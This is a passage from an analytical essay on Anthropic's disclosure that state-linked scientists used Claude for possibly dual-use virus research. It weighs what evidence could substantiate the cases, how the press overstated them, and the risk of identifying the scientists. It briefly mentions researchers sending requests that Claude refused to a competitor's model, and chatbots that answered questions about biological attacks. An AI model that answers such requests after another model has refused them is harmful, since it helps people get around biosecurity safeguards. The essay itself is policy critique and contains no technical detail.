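Anthropic said it looked beyond stated aims because skilled actors hide their intentions and some scientists may not know what their work is for. It cited Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons program in which most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The history is relevant, but by this argument no innocent-looking transcript can clear anyone, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. Koblentz would look at the scientist's publications, the institution and its funding, and whether the country has an active weapons program. He thought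 it would be a leap to treat the five cases as evidence of a secret weapons program.

Two former US officials who read Anthropic's account before publication were much more alarmed and made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defense programs at the Pentagon, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former CDC director, saw the account as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Volz reported that the two had reviewed the document but did not mention transcripts, so their comments can't confirm the cases.

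### Evidence that Anthropic could add

A developer can release a few biology transcripts if an expert removes the dangerous ones. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, gave a newspaper some conversations in which chatbots had answered questions about biological attacks, but withheld others he thought too dangerous to share (Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*). Readers could judge the released chats but had to trust Esvelt about the rest. In Anthropic's cases, even a harmless excerpt might contain a phrase from a grant application that colleagues would recognize.

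An attestation would be safer. The examiners would need security clearances, and at least one should know the ordinary research on these viruses well enough to notice what is unusual. They should separately judge whether the transcripts match Anthropic's account, whether the work could make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, and whether anything points to an intent to harm. The panel could publish its votes, as the NSABB did. Readers would learn a great deal from a result such as five to nothing on the first question and one to four on the third, without seeing any of the science. Anthropic should include a skeptic such as Koblentz and publish the panel's instructions so that readers know who set the agenda.

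Governments might have the evidence about institutions and funding that Koblentz wants. Anthropic shared the chikungunya findings with government authorities, but no government has publicly confirmed them. If one did, many readers would suspect it of blaming a rival. An agency could instead say, for example, that it had compared the case with its own information and found no link to a known weapons program. This narrower statement would be easier to believe and would also protect the scientists.

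Another AI company may be able to confirm part of the first case. The researchers' platform sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder noted that Anthropic did not name the model or say whether it had answered. The competitor could confirm that it found the platform in its logs, without mentioning the virus.

Hash commitments would help if the scientists later published their work, though they wouldn't make the cases more believable today. An examiner could compare the paper with the committed transcript, and a close match would show that Anthropic had described a real project. Open publication would also suggest, but not prove, that the work was ordinary science. Each commitment would need a secret random number, or readers could test guesses at the laboratory's name.

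Totals are the easiest to improve. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and "some" had notable dual-use potential. Readers don't know if "some" means three or fifteen, how many accounts the search covered, or what counted as one effort. The research organization Epoch AI made a similar complaint about AI companies' tests for biological risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The companies may be secretive for safety reasons, but outsiders can't tell what the tests measure.

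Anthropic could have divided the 35 into ordinary research, dual-use research, and research with direct evidence of intent to harm. If the last category was empty, saying so would have prevented a lot of misunderstanding. The categories would have to stay broad, because a table entry for one project at one military institute in one country would identify the people involved.

### The risk to scientists

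Several news outlets made accusations where Anthropic had expressed uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, made much the same claim. Gounder wrote that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to help the viruses dodge immune defenses, which is nearly the opposite of the plan Anthropic described.

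CNN's story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) applied the phrase "potentially concerning activity" to all 35 or so research efforts. Anthropic is partly to blame for this misreading, because it introduced the total right after a sentence about "potentially concerning activity". It also placed the cases under the heading of biological misuse, in a publication about threat actors. A short disclaimer in the chapter's introduction could not correct the impression this gave.

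These mistakes would have done much more damage if names had been published. In 2002 the US attorney general called Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, a "person of interest" in the anthrax letters that had killed five people the year before. Hatfill lost a university job and spent years under suspicion. The government eventually cleared him and paid him a settlement of millions of dollars. A scientist in Iran or Russia would have far less chance of winning a settlement from an American company.

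Such scientists may also have reason to fear their own governments. Anthropic wrote that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" to its models, and gave the fifth case as an example. An official in that scientist's country could treat that disclosure as a crime, even if the research was for a vaccine.

Readers can combine clues, so leaving out names doesn't remove the risk. Suppose 60 laboratories in the excluded countries study a certain virus, and six of them are at military institutes. If two of those six applied for a grant in the spring, a reader who knows the virus, the type of institute and the month can narrow the list to two. Colleagues may then avoid both laboratories, even though at least one is innocent.

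Naming an institution could help if it were developing weapons, since journals, suppliers and foreign partners could stop working with it. Anthropic can get much of that benefit by telling governments in confidence, so it was right to withhold the names when it had no evidence of intent. Anthropic could also have left out the military connection, but the connection was one of its main reasons for concern, and without it readers would have had even less evidence to judge.

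A scientist who recognizes their own project in the account cannot safely object, because a public reply would confirm who they are. Anthropic could let an outside examiner take such complaints in confidence, compare them with the transcripts, and publish a correction without naming anyone.
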